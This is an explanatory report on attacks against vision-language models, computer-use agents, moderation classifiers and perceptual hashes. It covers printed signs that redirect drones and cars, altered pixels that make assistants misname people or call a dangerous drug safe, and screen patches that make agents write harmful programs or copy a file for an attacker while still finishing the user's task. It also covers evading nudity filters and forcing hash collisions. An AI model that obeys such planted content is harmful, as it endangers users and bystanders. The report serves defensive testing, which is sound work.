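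NVIDIA's engineers attacked a model using a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. They had the model's weights, so they could use its gradient to decide how to change the picture. Early on, the raw score was 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go". After 20 small adjustments to the picture, the scores were 5.6 and 13.7. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so "go" had become about 3,400 times as probable as "stop".

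They then made the same model answer "eject". A conventional classifier for this job might have two classes, but a vision-language model effectively has one for every token in its vocabulary. The software that receives the answer may have no sensible way to handle some of those tokens.

### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker can put readable words in the scene, which the model may follow as if they came from its user. The attacker can also hide the words in an image so that they appear when software resizes it, as covered earlier. Alternatively, the attacker can make small pixel changes that cause the model to perceive something else or to produce text the attacker has written in advance. The knowledge an attacker needs differs greatly between these attacks.

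| Attack | What the attacker needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable words | The system's task, ideally its standing instructions, and a way to try out signs on the model | People can read the words too |
| Pixel changes that alter what the model perceives | Public image encoders similar to the target's | Large print in the picture often reveals the true content |
| Pixel changes that dictate an exact output | The target model's weights | The image usually fails on other models |

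### Signs that redirect a drone or a car

A written sign doesn't have to fool the image encoder, because the model is meant to read signs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2025) studied how such signs can affect robots, cars and drones whose decisions come from a vision-language model. They assumed an attacker who can query the model and knows its task and standing instructions, which sometimes leak or appear in product documentation, but doesn't know its weights.

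Designing each sign took two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, software tried each one on the target, and the language model used the results to propose better ones. Then a search chose the phrase and colours together. It drew random combinations, kept those that changed the target's decision in the most pictures, and drew the next batch from similar combinations. The sign had to work across a set of pictures because an attacker can't know exactly where the camera will be.

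Burbano and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on three tasks. In the first, a drone has to make an emergency landing on an empty roof or a crowded one. In the second, a research driving system called DriveLM prompts the model with a series of questions about six camera views and then picks an action, such as braking. In the third, a drone uses a tracker called CloudTrack to look for a particular police car. They also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car.

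The first three rows below are for pictures not used to design the signs. The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
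| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Although GPT-4o was the better model without an attack, it was more vulnerable to attack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its superior reading of text. InternVL made the dangerous choice in 51.3% of DriveLM cases with the attack sign present, but it also did so in a third of cases with no sign, so the attack explains only part of the 51.3%.

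Published figures for the drone landing vary. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives 68.1% for the landing and 81.8% for DriveLM. The revised paper keeps the DriveLM figure but gives 72.75% for the landing on the pictures used to design the sign.

The highest landing rate, 92%, comes from a closed-loop simulation, in which the model's decision moves the drone and so determines what the camera sees next. Without the sign, the drone landed on the safe roof every time. The scene was also different, with debris on the dangerous roof instead of people, and the model may give less weight to debris. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that a closed loop favours the attacker.

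The wording of the sign matters more than its colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with badly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, and one with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Using both well-chosen words and optimised colours raised the rate to 72.75%. The badly worded sign is also a control, showing that an arbitrary sign on the roof has little effect.

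For the robotic car, the researchers parked a second car in its path, so that the right command was to stop. They varied the lighting and the positions, photographed the scene through the car's own camera, and counted how often the model output a command to proceed. The percentages therefore measure how often the command was wrong, which isn't the same as how often the car would crash. A car with a separate automatic brake might still stop, and DriveLM isn't a commercial product, so these figures aren't estimates for commercial cars.

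GPT-4o's explanations are the most worrying part of the study. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. An operator who saw the hazard correctly listed in the model's description of the scene could easily conclude that the attack had failed.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mix of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's decisions. Bystanders may not understand these signs, which weakens the main practical objection to this attack.

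### Answers that people trust

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used altered pixels instead of words. They started with the picture that people would see, called the source, and chose a target for the model to perceive instead. Then they adjusted the source's pixels to solve

maximise Σ cos( f(x), f(target) ), subject to ‖x − source‖ ≤ ε

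The sum runs over several public CLIP-family encoders f, and cos is the similarity measure used in face checks. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The researchers had no access to the weights of the commercial models they attacked, and they used a technique about ten years old to show how little skill an attacker needs.

| Request to the model | Result with altered pictures |
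|---|---|
| Name this public figure (90 pictures, four models) | Failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and gave the attacker's chosen name in 22% to 54% |
| Is this historical photograph genuine? (8 pictures, six models) | Called it fake in 37.5% to 100% of answers |
| Redraw this explicit picture as a cartoon (100 pictures, three models) | Agreed in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on model and target |
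| Make a new picture of this public figure (100 pictures, one model) | Agreed in 86% of cases |
| Remove this woman's clothes (100 AI-generated pictures, one model) | Agreed in 81% of cases |

In the last three tests, the models refused every request with an unaltered picture. The new images mostly still showed what a person would see in the source, including the nudity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check depends on the encoder's output, which the attack has changed, while the image generator follows the visible content, which it has barely touched. (The next section covers dedicated moderation services.)

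The naming test covered Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both refuse to identify people from their faces. That refusal offers less protection than it seems to. When the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about an actor's death, both models named the wrong man every time, even though the article gave the actor's name.

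The results on historical photographs, where the target phrase was "fake news", are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected model and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview the most. But these pictures had been altered, and the models could often spot the altered version when asked, so some of the "fake" verdicts may have been a reaction to visible noise. Testing the same photographs with an equal amount of meaningless noise would show whether they were.

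Zhang and colleagues call the harm "authority laundering". A false claim gains a well-known assistant's reputation for honesty when it appears in the assistant's answer to a user who asked it to check a picture, whereas an attacker who posted the claim directly would have only their own credibility behind it. In one example, the researchers took a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects and altered the picture to resemble a prenatal supplement. With five of the six main models, all five attempts produced the answer that the drug was safe during pregnancy. In another example, Grok's answer recommended eating a death cap mushroom.

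Safety training doesn't help against this attack, because the model is answering honestly about what it perceives. For the same reason, the attack can't produce a falsehood that no honest description of a picture would give. If a user asks a model with access to the news who died today, no altered picture will make it name a living person. To create that false impression, the attacker would also have to control the question. For example, they could show readers a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, make the model perceive a portrait of a particular billionaire, and ask it only who is in the picture.

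The study measured the models' answers, not how many people believed them. The attack also has practical weaknesses. With a perturbation budget of 4 steps out of 255, the models almost never gave the attacker's chosen name. Most tests used 8 steps, which can be visible in a sharp picture. The drug packages needed 32 because the models could read the print on the box. Long answers sometimes mentioned the supplement or drug that the attacker had substituted. When a user asked specifically what an altered article said, the model read the headline correctly.

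Letting the model search the web may not help either. When Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search an altered portrait, it returned results about the wrong man.

### Agents that work from screenshots

A wrong label does harm only through the rule or person that uses it, so its effects are usually foreseeable. The effects of an agent's mistakes are harder to foresee because the agent can act on them itself. Li and colleagues describe how each added ability, from perception to planning to tool use, lets an error spread further. For example, an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones because it misread an image.

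A computer-use agent takes a screenshot, sends it to a vision-language model with the user's request, and converts the answer into clicks, keystrokes or commands. It then takes another screenshot and repeats the process. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a patch covering about one-seventh of the screen so that the model would write out a harmful program. They tested the patch in a desktop wallpaper and in a picture on a social media site, which an attacker could post without access to the victim's computer.

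A patch made for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It worked 31% to 100% of the time with other requests on the same screenshot, but never on a different screenshot. Patches made for many requests and layouts succeeded on every new combination of request and screen when the model always chose the most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time when its choices were more random. When the agent used different software to locate the buttons and text on the screen, these patches still succeeded in 40% to 98% of cases at the less random setting.

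These rates are for models whose weights the researchers had. They built one patch to work on three versions of Llama 3.2. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on each, but it didn't transfer effectively to a fourth version.

The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results makes sense. To make a model mistake one face for another, the attacker only has to move the picture towards a general concept, which different encoders represent in similar ways. A program has to be exactly right. The shorter of the two programs was 33 tokens long, and if a new model had a 90% chance of producing each token correctly, the chance of the whole program would be

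0.9³³ ≈ 3%

Evidence as of May 2026 indicates that attacks that alter what a model perceives transfer to closed commercial models, while attacks that dictate its commands mostly don't. Attacks that use readable words don't need to transfer from another model if the attacker can query the target model itself. The commercial models in Zhang and colleagues' tests already have successors, so an operator should repeat the tests on the version it uses, even if that version is more capable in general, given GPT-4o's results with signs.

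### Measuring the action instead of the caption

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the program the attacker wanted. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the attack affected the computer. They placed altered patches on web pages they controlled and gave five open agents ordinary tasks involving those pages. They tested 600 cases, combining 15 harmful aims, two pages, four tasks and the five agents. For each case, they recorded whether the model produced the attacker's text, whether the agent's software accepted it as the intended action, and whether the computer changed as the attacker wanted.

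| Model behind the agent | Produced the text | Accepted as an action | Changed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

A test that checked only the models' text would have ranked UI-TARS as the most dangerous, although it was the only model that did no damage. Liu and colleagues attribute its failures to missed clicks and repeated actions, not to any safeguard. A more competent version might carry out the attack, so the 0% result gives little reassurance about the next release.

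The patches were also sensitive to position. In one check, a patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 after the researchers moved it. The researchers also tested each patch on the model it was designed to attack, so these results are an upper estimate for an attacker who has to guess which model is in use.

In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker, and then resumed installing the program the user had asked for. The user would have seen a finished job, and a test that only checks whether the agent completes its task would count the run as a success.

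Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. A test along these lines could go as follows:

1. The tester lists the outcomes that would hurt, such as a payment to the wrong account, and writes a check for each that looks at the payment system itself and not at the agent's summary.
2. The agent runs on an isolated copy of the system with invented suppliers and money, first with normal invoices, to count the errors it makes anyway.
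3. The tester adds altered invoices through the same inbox that outsiders use. Some contain misleading words, some have altered pixels, and some have a harmless patch of the same size as a control.
4. For each run, the tester saves the picture the model received, its answer, the action the software accepted and the final state of the accounts.
5. The tester repeats each case at least ten times, because the same input can produce different answers.

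Saving a record of each stage shows where the attack stopped. If a fixed rule rejected the payment, the operator can keep that rule when replacing the model, but if the agent merely clicked in the wrong place, the attack failed only by chance.

For an assistant that only answers questions, the final outcome is the statement a user would act on. The tester should ask about each altered picture in several ways, including a request for a one-line answer, because a longer answer may include details that expose the error. A medical assistant should fail the test if it calls a dangerous drug safe, even if it describes the packet accurately.

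### What the defences can and can't stop

Researchers have proposed many more defences for these systems than they have tested. Burbano and colleagues discuss filtering out text, training models to ignore it, and methods with mathematical guarantees, but give no results for any of them. A filter that removes all text would also remove the words on stop signs and on the handwritten board of someone directing traffic around an accident. Accepting only authenticated instructions could work in a home with a few known people, but not on a public street.

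The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports one of the few figures for a defended commercial model. When attackers had ten attempts, prompt attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in more than 30% of cases. That model is no longer current, and the figure isn't specific to images. If every case were equally hard, the success rate would be only about 3.5% per attempt, which shows how much limiting attempts can reduce the risk.

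Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about altered pixels, citing Tramèr and colleagues, who broke all 13 of the defences they examined with adaptive attacks. Even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker with 20 independent variants would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and could test the variants on a private account first. Zhang and colleagues see more promise in having the model explain what it perceives, so that a user can notice when the description doesn't match the picture. This helps only if the user reads the explanation, and GPT-4o's reasoning about the robotic car shows that a model can describe an image accurately and still make a dangerous decision.

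Restricting the model's output is easy and removes the strangest failures. If the software for a traffic light accepts only "stop" and "go", it will discard any other output, such as "eject". It will still accept a wrong "go", so the operator is left with the smaller problem of wrong labels.

For agents, Aichberger and colleagues propose a separate checker that compares the next action with the user's request. The checker never receives the image, so a patch can't influence it. They haven't measured how well it works. It should catch an agent that starts copying private files when the user asked for a summary of a web page. It would help the company with the invoices much less, because paying the account shown on the invoice is what the user requested, and without the image the checker can't detect that the account number is wrong. The company would need to compare the account with the one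 it already has on file for that supplier.

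## Checking filters for prohibited images

When they can, platforms screen uploads by using perceptual hashes to match them to pictures that moderators have already banned. This avoids having to judge what a picture shows, which a classifier must do if nobody has seen the picture before.

A classifier can catch new pictures, but it also flags some innocent ones. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, catch only uploads that closely resemble a picture a person has already examined, so a match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag.

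### A hash of eight bits

A toy hash for matching pictures divides each one into eight blocks and writes 1 for each block brighter than the average and 0 for each darker block. If the brightness values are 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 70, 50 and 170, the average is 120 and the code is 11001001. The filter stores this code and counts the positions where another picture's code differs. It reports a match if this count, called the Hamming distance, is no greater than a threshold.

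Suppose three copies of the banned picture are in circulation. A recompressed copy still has the code 11001001, at distance 0. A copy with a caption has 11001011, at distance 1, and a cropped copy has 01001011, at distance 2. There are 256 possible codes, and if unrelated pictures are spread evenly over them, the filter behaves like this:

| Threshold | Copies caught | Codes that count as a match | Unrelated pictures matched |
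|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 | 14.5% |

A longer list of banned pictures makes this worse, because an innocent picture has more chances to match something. With 20 unrelated entries and a threshold of 1, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 9/256)²⁰ ≈ 51%

Real hashes have more bits (PDQ has 256), so accidental matches are far rarer. The operator still has to choose a threshold, and a looser one catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

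### Classifiers before anyone attacks them

An operator needs to know how often a classifier errs on ordinary pictures before it can judge what an attack adds. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories and ran eight classifiers on them. Five were conventional, and three used vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, which is now an old model. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags):

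F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4V scored 0.847 on sexual images but only 0.423 on hateful ones. In the hate category, it missed 14.4% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. A conventional classifier called Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. Neither would be acceptable as the only check. The task is difficult partly because people also disagree about such images. The researchers who labelled the images agreed with one another 78% of the time.

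Qu and colleagues then attacked the seven classifiers whose weights they had. They report average accuracies under attack of 29% to 51% for the conventional classifiers and 56% to 73% for the two built on vision-language models. These averages overstate the filters' robustness, because one of the four attacks was only random noise, which barely reduced accuracy. Under projected gradient descent, the strongest common test, the conventional classifiers got at most 0.3% of the images right, while the other two got between 47% and 71%.

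They also fine-tuned one of the vision-language models on their own images, and its average accuracy under attack rose to 95%. That is a surprisingly large gain for training that included no adversarial examples. The standard attacks may have worked badly on the new model, rather than the model being hard to fool. An adaptive attack would help to settle which explanation is right.

### Altered images in criminal use

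*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) found that criminals alter pictures on a large scale to get past image classifiers, which the phishing pages described earlier did not establish. In 2018, the team collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba, a forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which ban explicit pictures. Of these, 4,353 were altered sexual advertisements, about one in a thousand.

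Finding these images was difficult because they were made to evade detectors. The researchers exploited two things that an advertiser can't give up. The picture has to carry a contact, such as a web address or a QR code, and enough of the sexual content has to stay recognisable to attract customers. Their software therefore worked in four steps:

1. It kept only images that contained text or a QR code.
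2. It located each person in the picture.
3. It ran a classifier on each person separately, so that distortion elsewhere in the picture couldn't affect the result.
4. It ran the images that this classifier flagged through four existing detectors, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

In a test set of 500 images, half of them altered advertisements, the software found 85% of the altered advertisements, and 91% of the images it reported were correct. When only one image in a thousand is a target, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real finds, so the 91% can't be assumed to hold for the four million. The researchers describe their finds as confirmed, which matters more than the test score.

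The four detectors came from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. Each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the altered advertisements, and 35.6% of the advertisements got past all four. These rates understate how well the detectors worked, because they exclude images that all four caught.

Unlike laboratory adversarial examples, the pictures had changes that anyone could see. About half contained added noise, and about a third had something covering part of the picture. An advertiser doesn't mind if customers notice the noise, as long as they can still tell what is on offer. Yuan and colleagues searched for near-invisible changes that beat every detector and found none. To check that their software could detect such images, they made 200 with a gradient attack, and the software caught 196.

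Most of the advertisements sold pornographic videos, websites and apps. Others were for gambling, drugs and goods in video games, and a few offered child abuse material. The largest campaign used 1,325 altered pictures, posted from 1,314 accounts, to promote at least seven sexual apps. The advertisers spread some of the advertisements through accounts they had taken over from ordinary users.

By the end of August 2018, Baidu had removed 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. A smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six altered advertisements. Yuan and colleagues suggest that China's strict ban gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. This fits the rule that attackers do only as much work as they need to get past the filter.

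Of the 1,325 pictures in the largest campaign, 1,238 were variants of a single image. A classifier has to process each variant separately, but a hash of the original might match many of them, which is a good reason to run both kinds of filter.

### Three commercial services in 2026

Many smaller platforms rent their classifiers. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested three that anyone can use: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They altered images in seven ways of the kind that any photo editor offers, without using gradients or knowing how the services worked. Three were fixed colour changes, and four added noise or blur of adjustable strength.

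Each service received the same 1,000 pornographic images. The success rate is the share of images that a service flagged at first but passed after the change.

| Measure | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when unaltered | 96.2% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Passed after the most successful colour change | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Passed after either of the other colour changes | At most 3.12% | At most 1.12% | At most 4.17% |
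| Passed after one kind of noise, with a limit on how far the picture could change | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

A platform also has to count the images that a service misses without any attack. If the service still misses those after the attack, the most successful colour change leaves about 46% of the pictures unflagged at Amazon, 16% at OpenAI and 8% at Google. Google's service looks the best here, but the comparison used only pornographic images, so it gives no false alarm rates, and a filter can score well by flagging too much. Alecci and colleagues also counted an image as flagged if Amazon returned any moderation label, so a platform that acts only on certain labels would get different results.

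They also tested OpenAI's service on other material, because it is free to use. The same colour change succeeded on 34.66% of the violent, sexual and self-harm images that the service had flagged in the UnsafeBench collection, and on 21.47% of the flagged pictures in a collection of memes. Averaged over all the changes, the service was weakest on self-harm among the three UnsafeBench categories, so an operator that cares most about self-harm can't rely on a test of pornography.

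These rates are well below the 100% that gain-map files achieved against six moderation services, but the changes need no special file format or screen. The rates are also for a single attempt, so they should be higher on a platform that allows unlimited retries.

### How much has changed since 2019

In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. They used 300 images, 100 each of pornography, violence and politicians, and attacked only those that a service had recognised. Attacks using simple image processing succeeded 100% of the time in almost every test.

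The gap between that 100% and the 2026 rates is not good evidence of a large improvement, because the two tests had different rules. In 2019 the researchers strengthened some of the changes until they worked, even when this badly damaged the picture. The closest equivalent in the 2026 study is a test of OpenAI's service with no limit on damage, in which between 86% and 100% of the images eventually passed, depending on the kind of noise or blur. On this measure, the filters have hardly improved.

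Attack success rates were already lower in 2019 when the damage to the picture was limited. When Li and colleagues changed only a limited number of pixels on the people in pornographic pictures, the success rate was 12% at Alibaba, 13% at Baidu, 50% at Amazon, 59% at Google and 91% at Microsoft. Google's and Amazon's rates were lower in 2026, but the two studies used different changes and limits, so the gap may not be due to better models. Both studies also tested the same fixed colour change, which had little or no effect on most of the pornography filters in 2019 and still had little effect in 2026.

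The services seem to recognise more unaltered pornography than they did in 2019. Google flagged 90 of 100 such images that year and 985 of 1,000 in 2026, while Amazon went from 84 of 100 to 962 of 1,000. The two tests used different pictures. OpenAI says it built its service on GPT-4o, which can also read text in a meme, so the newer kind of filter can cover more types of content. But neither study is evidence that a larger model makes a filter secure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a platform that uses a newer model should run the test again.

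### When a banned picture no longer matches

Hashes can fail in two ways. In evasion, someone alters a banned picture so that its code falls outside the matching threshold. In a collision, an innocent picture has a code that matches a banned picture's. Evasion is usually easier, for the same reason that avoiding face recognition is easier than impersonating someone.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested evasion attacks on five hashes: PDQ, two versions of pHash, and the simpler aHash and dHash. They filled a database with 100,000 ordinary photographs to stand in for banned pictures, and attacked 1,000 of them in each of ten rounds. They assumed that the attacker could obtain the code of any image but didn't know how the hash worked.

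The attack succeeded on every picture for four of the hashes and on all but one for aHash. The altered pictures still showed the same content. PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

An operator might respond by adding the altered versions to the list. To test whether this would help, Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions' codes were about as far from one another as from the original's code, so blocking one version would rarely block another.

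The other obvious response is to loosen the threshold, but that would produce an enormous number of false matches. The researchers estimated how many innocent images each hash would flag per day on WhatsApp, where users shared about 4.5 billion images daily in 2017.

| Hash | Strictest threshold tested | Middle | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
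| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

Evasion worked at all of these thresholds. The mathematics of PDQ and pHash helps to explain why loosening the threshold is such a bad bargain. Both pass a shrunken picture through a linear transform A, which keeps the coarse pattern and discards fine detail. If δ is the change to that picture, the output changes by Aδ, and the transform never makes a change larger:

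‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

To move the output by a distance T, measured before rounding to bits, an attacker must therefore change the picture by at least T. Doubling the threshold doubles this minimum, but false matches grow much faster. Raising PDQ's threshold by less than a third, from the strictest setting to the loosest, multiplied false matches by about 1,600.

False matches are also more common than the toy hash would suggest, because real pictures aren't spread evenly over the possible codes. For example, many photographs have a bright sky above darker ground. At pHash's middle threshold, about 2.3% of innocent images matched something on the list, roughly ten times the rate that evenly spread codes would give. The WhatsApp figures are rough, because they come from a research collection with many photographs of similar subjects, and a real list would contain different pictures.

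Keeping the hash secret offers some protection, since an attacker who can't compute codes has to guess. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, tested this on reverse image search engines, which look for other copies of a picture. They used a hash on their own computer to design changes to pictures, as in a transfer attack, and then submitted the altered pictures. On TinEye and Microsoft's Bing, the first page of results no longer included the original or related pictures in any test. The attack succeeded on 64% of the pictures on Google, and on Yandex it raised the share of irrelevant results to 90%.

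A search engine differs from a filter because it ranks billions of pictures and may use more than a hash. The results do show that secrecy alone is weak protection, at least against evasion. A filter that runs on the platform's servers still has an advantage over one on users' phones, because the platform can limit how many pictures a person tries and can change the hash without telling anyone.

Operators can test their own hashes without handling illegal material by filling a test list with harmless photographs, as Jain and colleagues did. They can then measure how often the filter catches ordinary copies of those photographs, such as screenshots and crops, how often it catches deliberately altered copies, and how many unrelated pictures it matches. The unrelated pictures should be like those their users upload.

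### When an innocent picture matches

The oldest collision attacks targeted systems that used hashes to check whether a picture was authentic, rather than filters. In earlier experiments described by Hao and colleagues, researchers changed the number on a car's licence plate, or inserted a small flag, without changing the picture's hash, so the system accepted the altered picture as the original. These attacks were mostly manual and didn't work on every picture.

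Newer hashes that use neural networks make the work easier to automate. NeuralHash, which Apple designed to run on its devices, has two stages. A neural network first turns the picture into a vector, much as a face recognition system does, so that altered copies of one picture get similar vectors. The second stage divides the space of vectors with a set of flat boundaries and writes one bit for each, depending on which side the vector v falls:

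bit = 1 if w · v ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With w = (−1, 2) and v = (0.30, 0.10), the product is −0.10 and the bit is 0. If the vector shifts to (0.25, 0.15), the product is 0.05 and the bit becomes 1. Someone who has the network can use its gradient to find changes to a picture that will move the picture's vector across chosen boundaries. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) used NeuralHash as its test case and reported that slight changes to an image could prevent a match or force one.

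To force a match, an attacker needs the code of a banned picture. They can compute it from the picture itself, which may be a crime to possess, or get it from a leaked list. They can then alter harmless pictures to produce the same code, and send one to a person they want to incriminate or thousands to exhaust the reviewers. A reviewer who looks at such a picture will see that it is harmless, so a forced match is unlikely to lead to a conviction on its own. In the meantime, it can still expose private photographs to a stranger or get an account suspended.

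Checking each match with a second hash, which the platform keeps on its own servers, should remove most forced collisions, because the attacker would have to match two codes without being able to compute the second. The second check does not prevent evasion, because a picture that fails to match the first hash never reaches it.

### Scanning on users' phones

Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company can't filter images on its servers because it can't see them. In client-side scanning, the phone computes an image's hash before encrypting the image, and the system compares the hash with those of banned images. Apple proposed a version in 2021 for photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage, and dropped the plan the following year.

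Governments and others who favour scanning say that encryption lets people share child abuse and terrorist material unnoticed. Earlier proposals would have given the authorities a key to everyone's messages. Supporters argue that scanning on the phone is much less intrusive because it can leave every picture that doesn't match unread. Apple's design went further by letting the company decrypt matched images only after an account had reached a set number of matches.

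Critics reply that people who want to evade the scanner will succeed. An attacker with the phone has the hash function, so they can test altered pictures in private for as long as they like. Apple called it "expected behavior" that others could access its model in a published version of its phone software. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, adds that an alteration that defeats one hash will probably defeat many others, so replacing the hash may not help for long.

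The best reply is that a filter can be useful without stopping everyone. The Chinese advertisers used crude changes even though better methods existed, and some people who share illegal pictures surely take no precautions. But one skilled person can write an evasion program for others to use. The experiments measure what a determined attacker can do, not how many offenders would try. They refute the claim that scanning would stop careful offenders, but they don't show how many careless ones it would catch.

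The second dispute is about false matches. Jain and colleagues assumed that one in 10,000 pictures on WhatsApp is illegal, or 450,000 a day. At PDQ's strictest threshold, 1 million innocent pictures a day would also match, so about two-thirds of flagged pictures would be innocent even if the filter caught every illegal one.

Requiring several matches per account, as Apple planned, answers much of this objection. At a false match rate of 0.02% per picture, about the lowest in the study, a user with 1,000 photographs would have 0.2 false matches on average. If one match is enough to expose a picture, about 18% of such users would have at least one picture exposed. If the system requires ten matches, and matches are independent, the chance that any one user has pictures exposed falls to about one in 40 trillion.

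However, matches aren't independent. Someone who takes 30 nearly identical photographs of the same scene may get 30 false matches or none. The calculation also covers only accidental matches, and an attacker can send as many forced collisions as the threshold requires. Requiring several matches therefore protects much better against accidents than against attacks. It would also miss someone who shares fewer banned pictures than the threshold.

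The critics' third objection is about who controls the list. The codes don't reveal what the original pictures showed, so a user can't tell whether the list covers only child abuse or also political posters. *Bugs in our Pockets* points out that someone who supplies pictures for the list can also poison it. An operator could accept only entries that two independent organisations in different countries have each submitted. This would make secret additions harder, but users would still have to trust those organisations. A law could also later require the operator to add other material, however good the hash is.

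Detecting new images as well as known ones would require a classifier on the phone, and the case for that is weaker. In the 2026 tests, simple changes got images past three commercial classifiers running on companies' servers. A phone usually has room only for a smaller model, and the phone's owner can study it. At WhatsApp's 2017 volume, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 45 million innocent pictures a day.

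On the evidence available in 2026, scanning for known images could catch people who share them unaltered, with a tolerable rate of accidental errors if it requires several matches. Even with better hashes, it would remain a political question whether this justifies putting a scanner with a secret list on everyone's phone. The technical evidence for scanning phones for new images is much weaker, and anyone who proposes it should first publish its error rates on ordinary users' photographs and under adaptive attack.

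## Checking whether an image is authentic

A newspaper with a photograph of an air strike, or an insurer with one of a dented car, has to find out whether a camera recorded the scene and whether anyone changed the picture afterwards. Its staff can examine the pixels for traces of editing or AI generation, test for a watermark, or check a signed provenance record attached to the file. Watermarks and provenance records help only if someone added them before the picture began to circulate, so for many pictures staff can examine only the pixels.

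### What a forensic detector looks for

Every camera sensor has tiny manufacturing flaws that make some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others. These flaws leave the same faint pattern in every photograph from that camera. An examiner can estimate the pattern from a set of the camera's photographs, then check for it in a disputed one. If the pattern is missing only around one person, someone may have pasted that person in. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, trace this method to a 2006 paper and report that police have used it extensively.

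Examiners also look for colour fringes from the lens, signs that a file has been JPEG-compressed twice, and inconsistent shadows or reflections. Many image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which can leave a regular pattern too faint for a person to see.

These methods rely on assumptions about cameras and files that are often wrong. Phones now process photographs heavily before saving them, and social networks shrink and recompress uploads. Researchers therefore turned to neural networks trained on real and fake examples. As Barni and colleagues describe, these networks do much better than hand-designed methods on low-quality compressed video, but do poorly on fakes made with generators and editing tools missing from their training data.

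### Hiding the traces

Counter-forensics is the practice of hiding traces of manipulation from an examiner. Before neural detectors, a forger had to know which trace the examiner would check and disguise it. Against a neural detector, the forger can use the gradient to find whatever the detector relies on.

Carlini and Farid (2020) demonstrated this in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, using a detector that had seemed unusually strong. It was trained on pictures from one generator but also recognised fakes from ten others, and it still worked after blurring and compression. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture.

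| Attack | Knowledge of the detector | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.966 |
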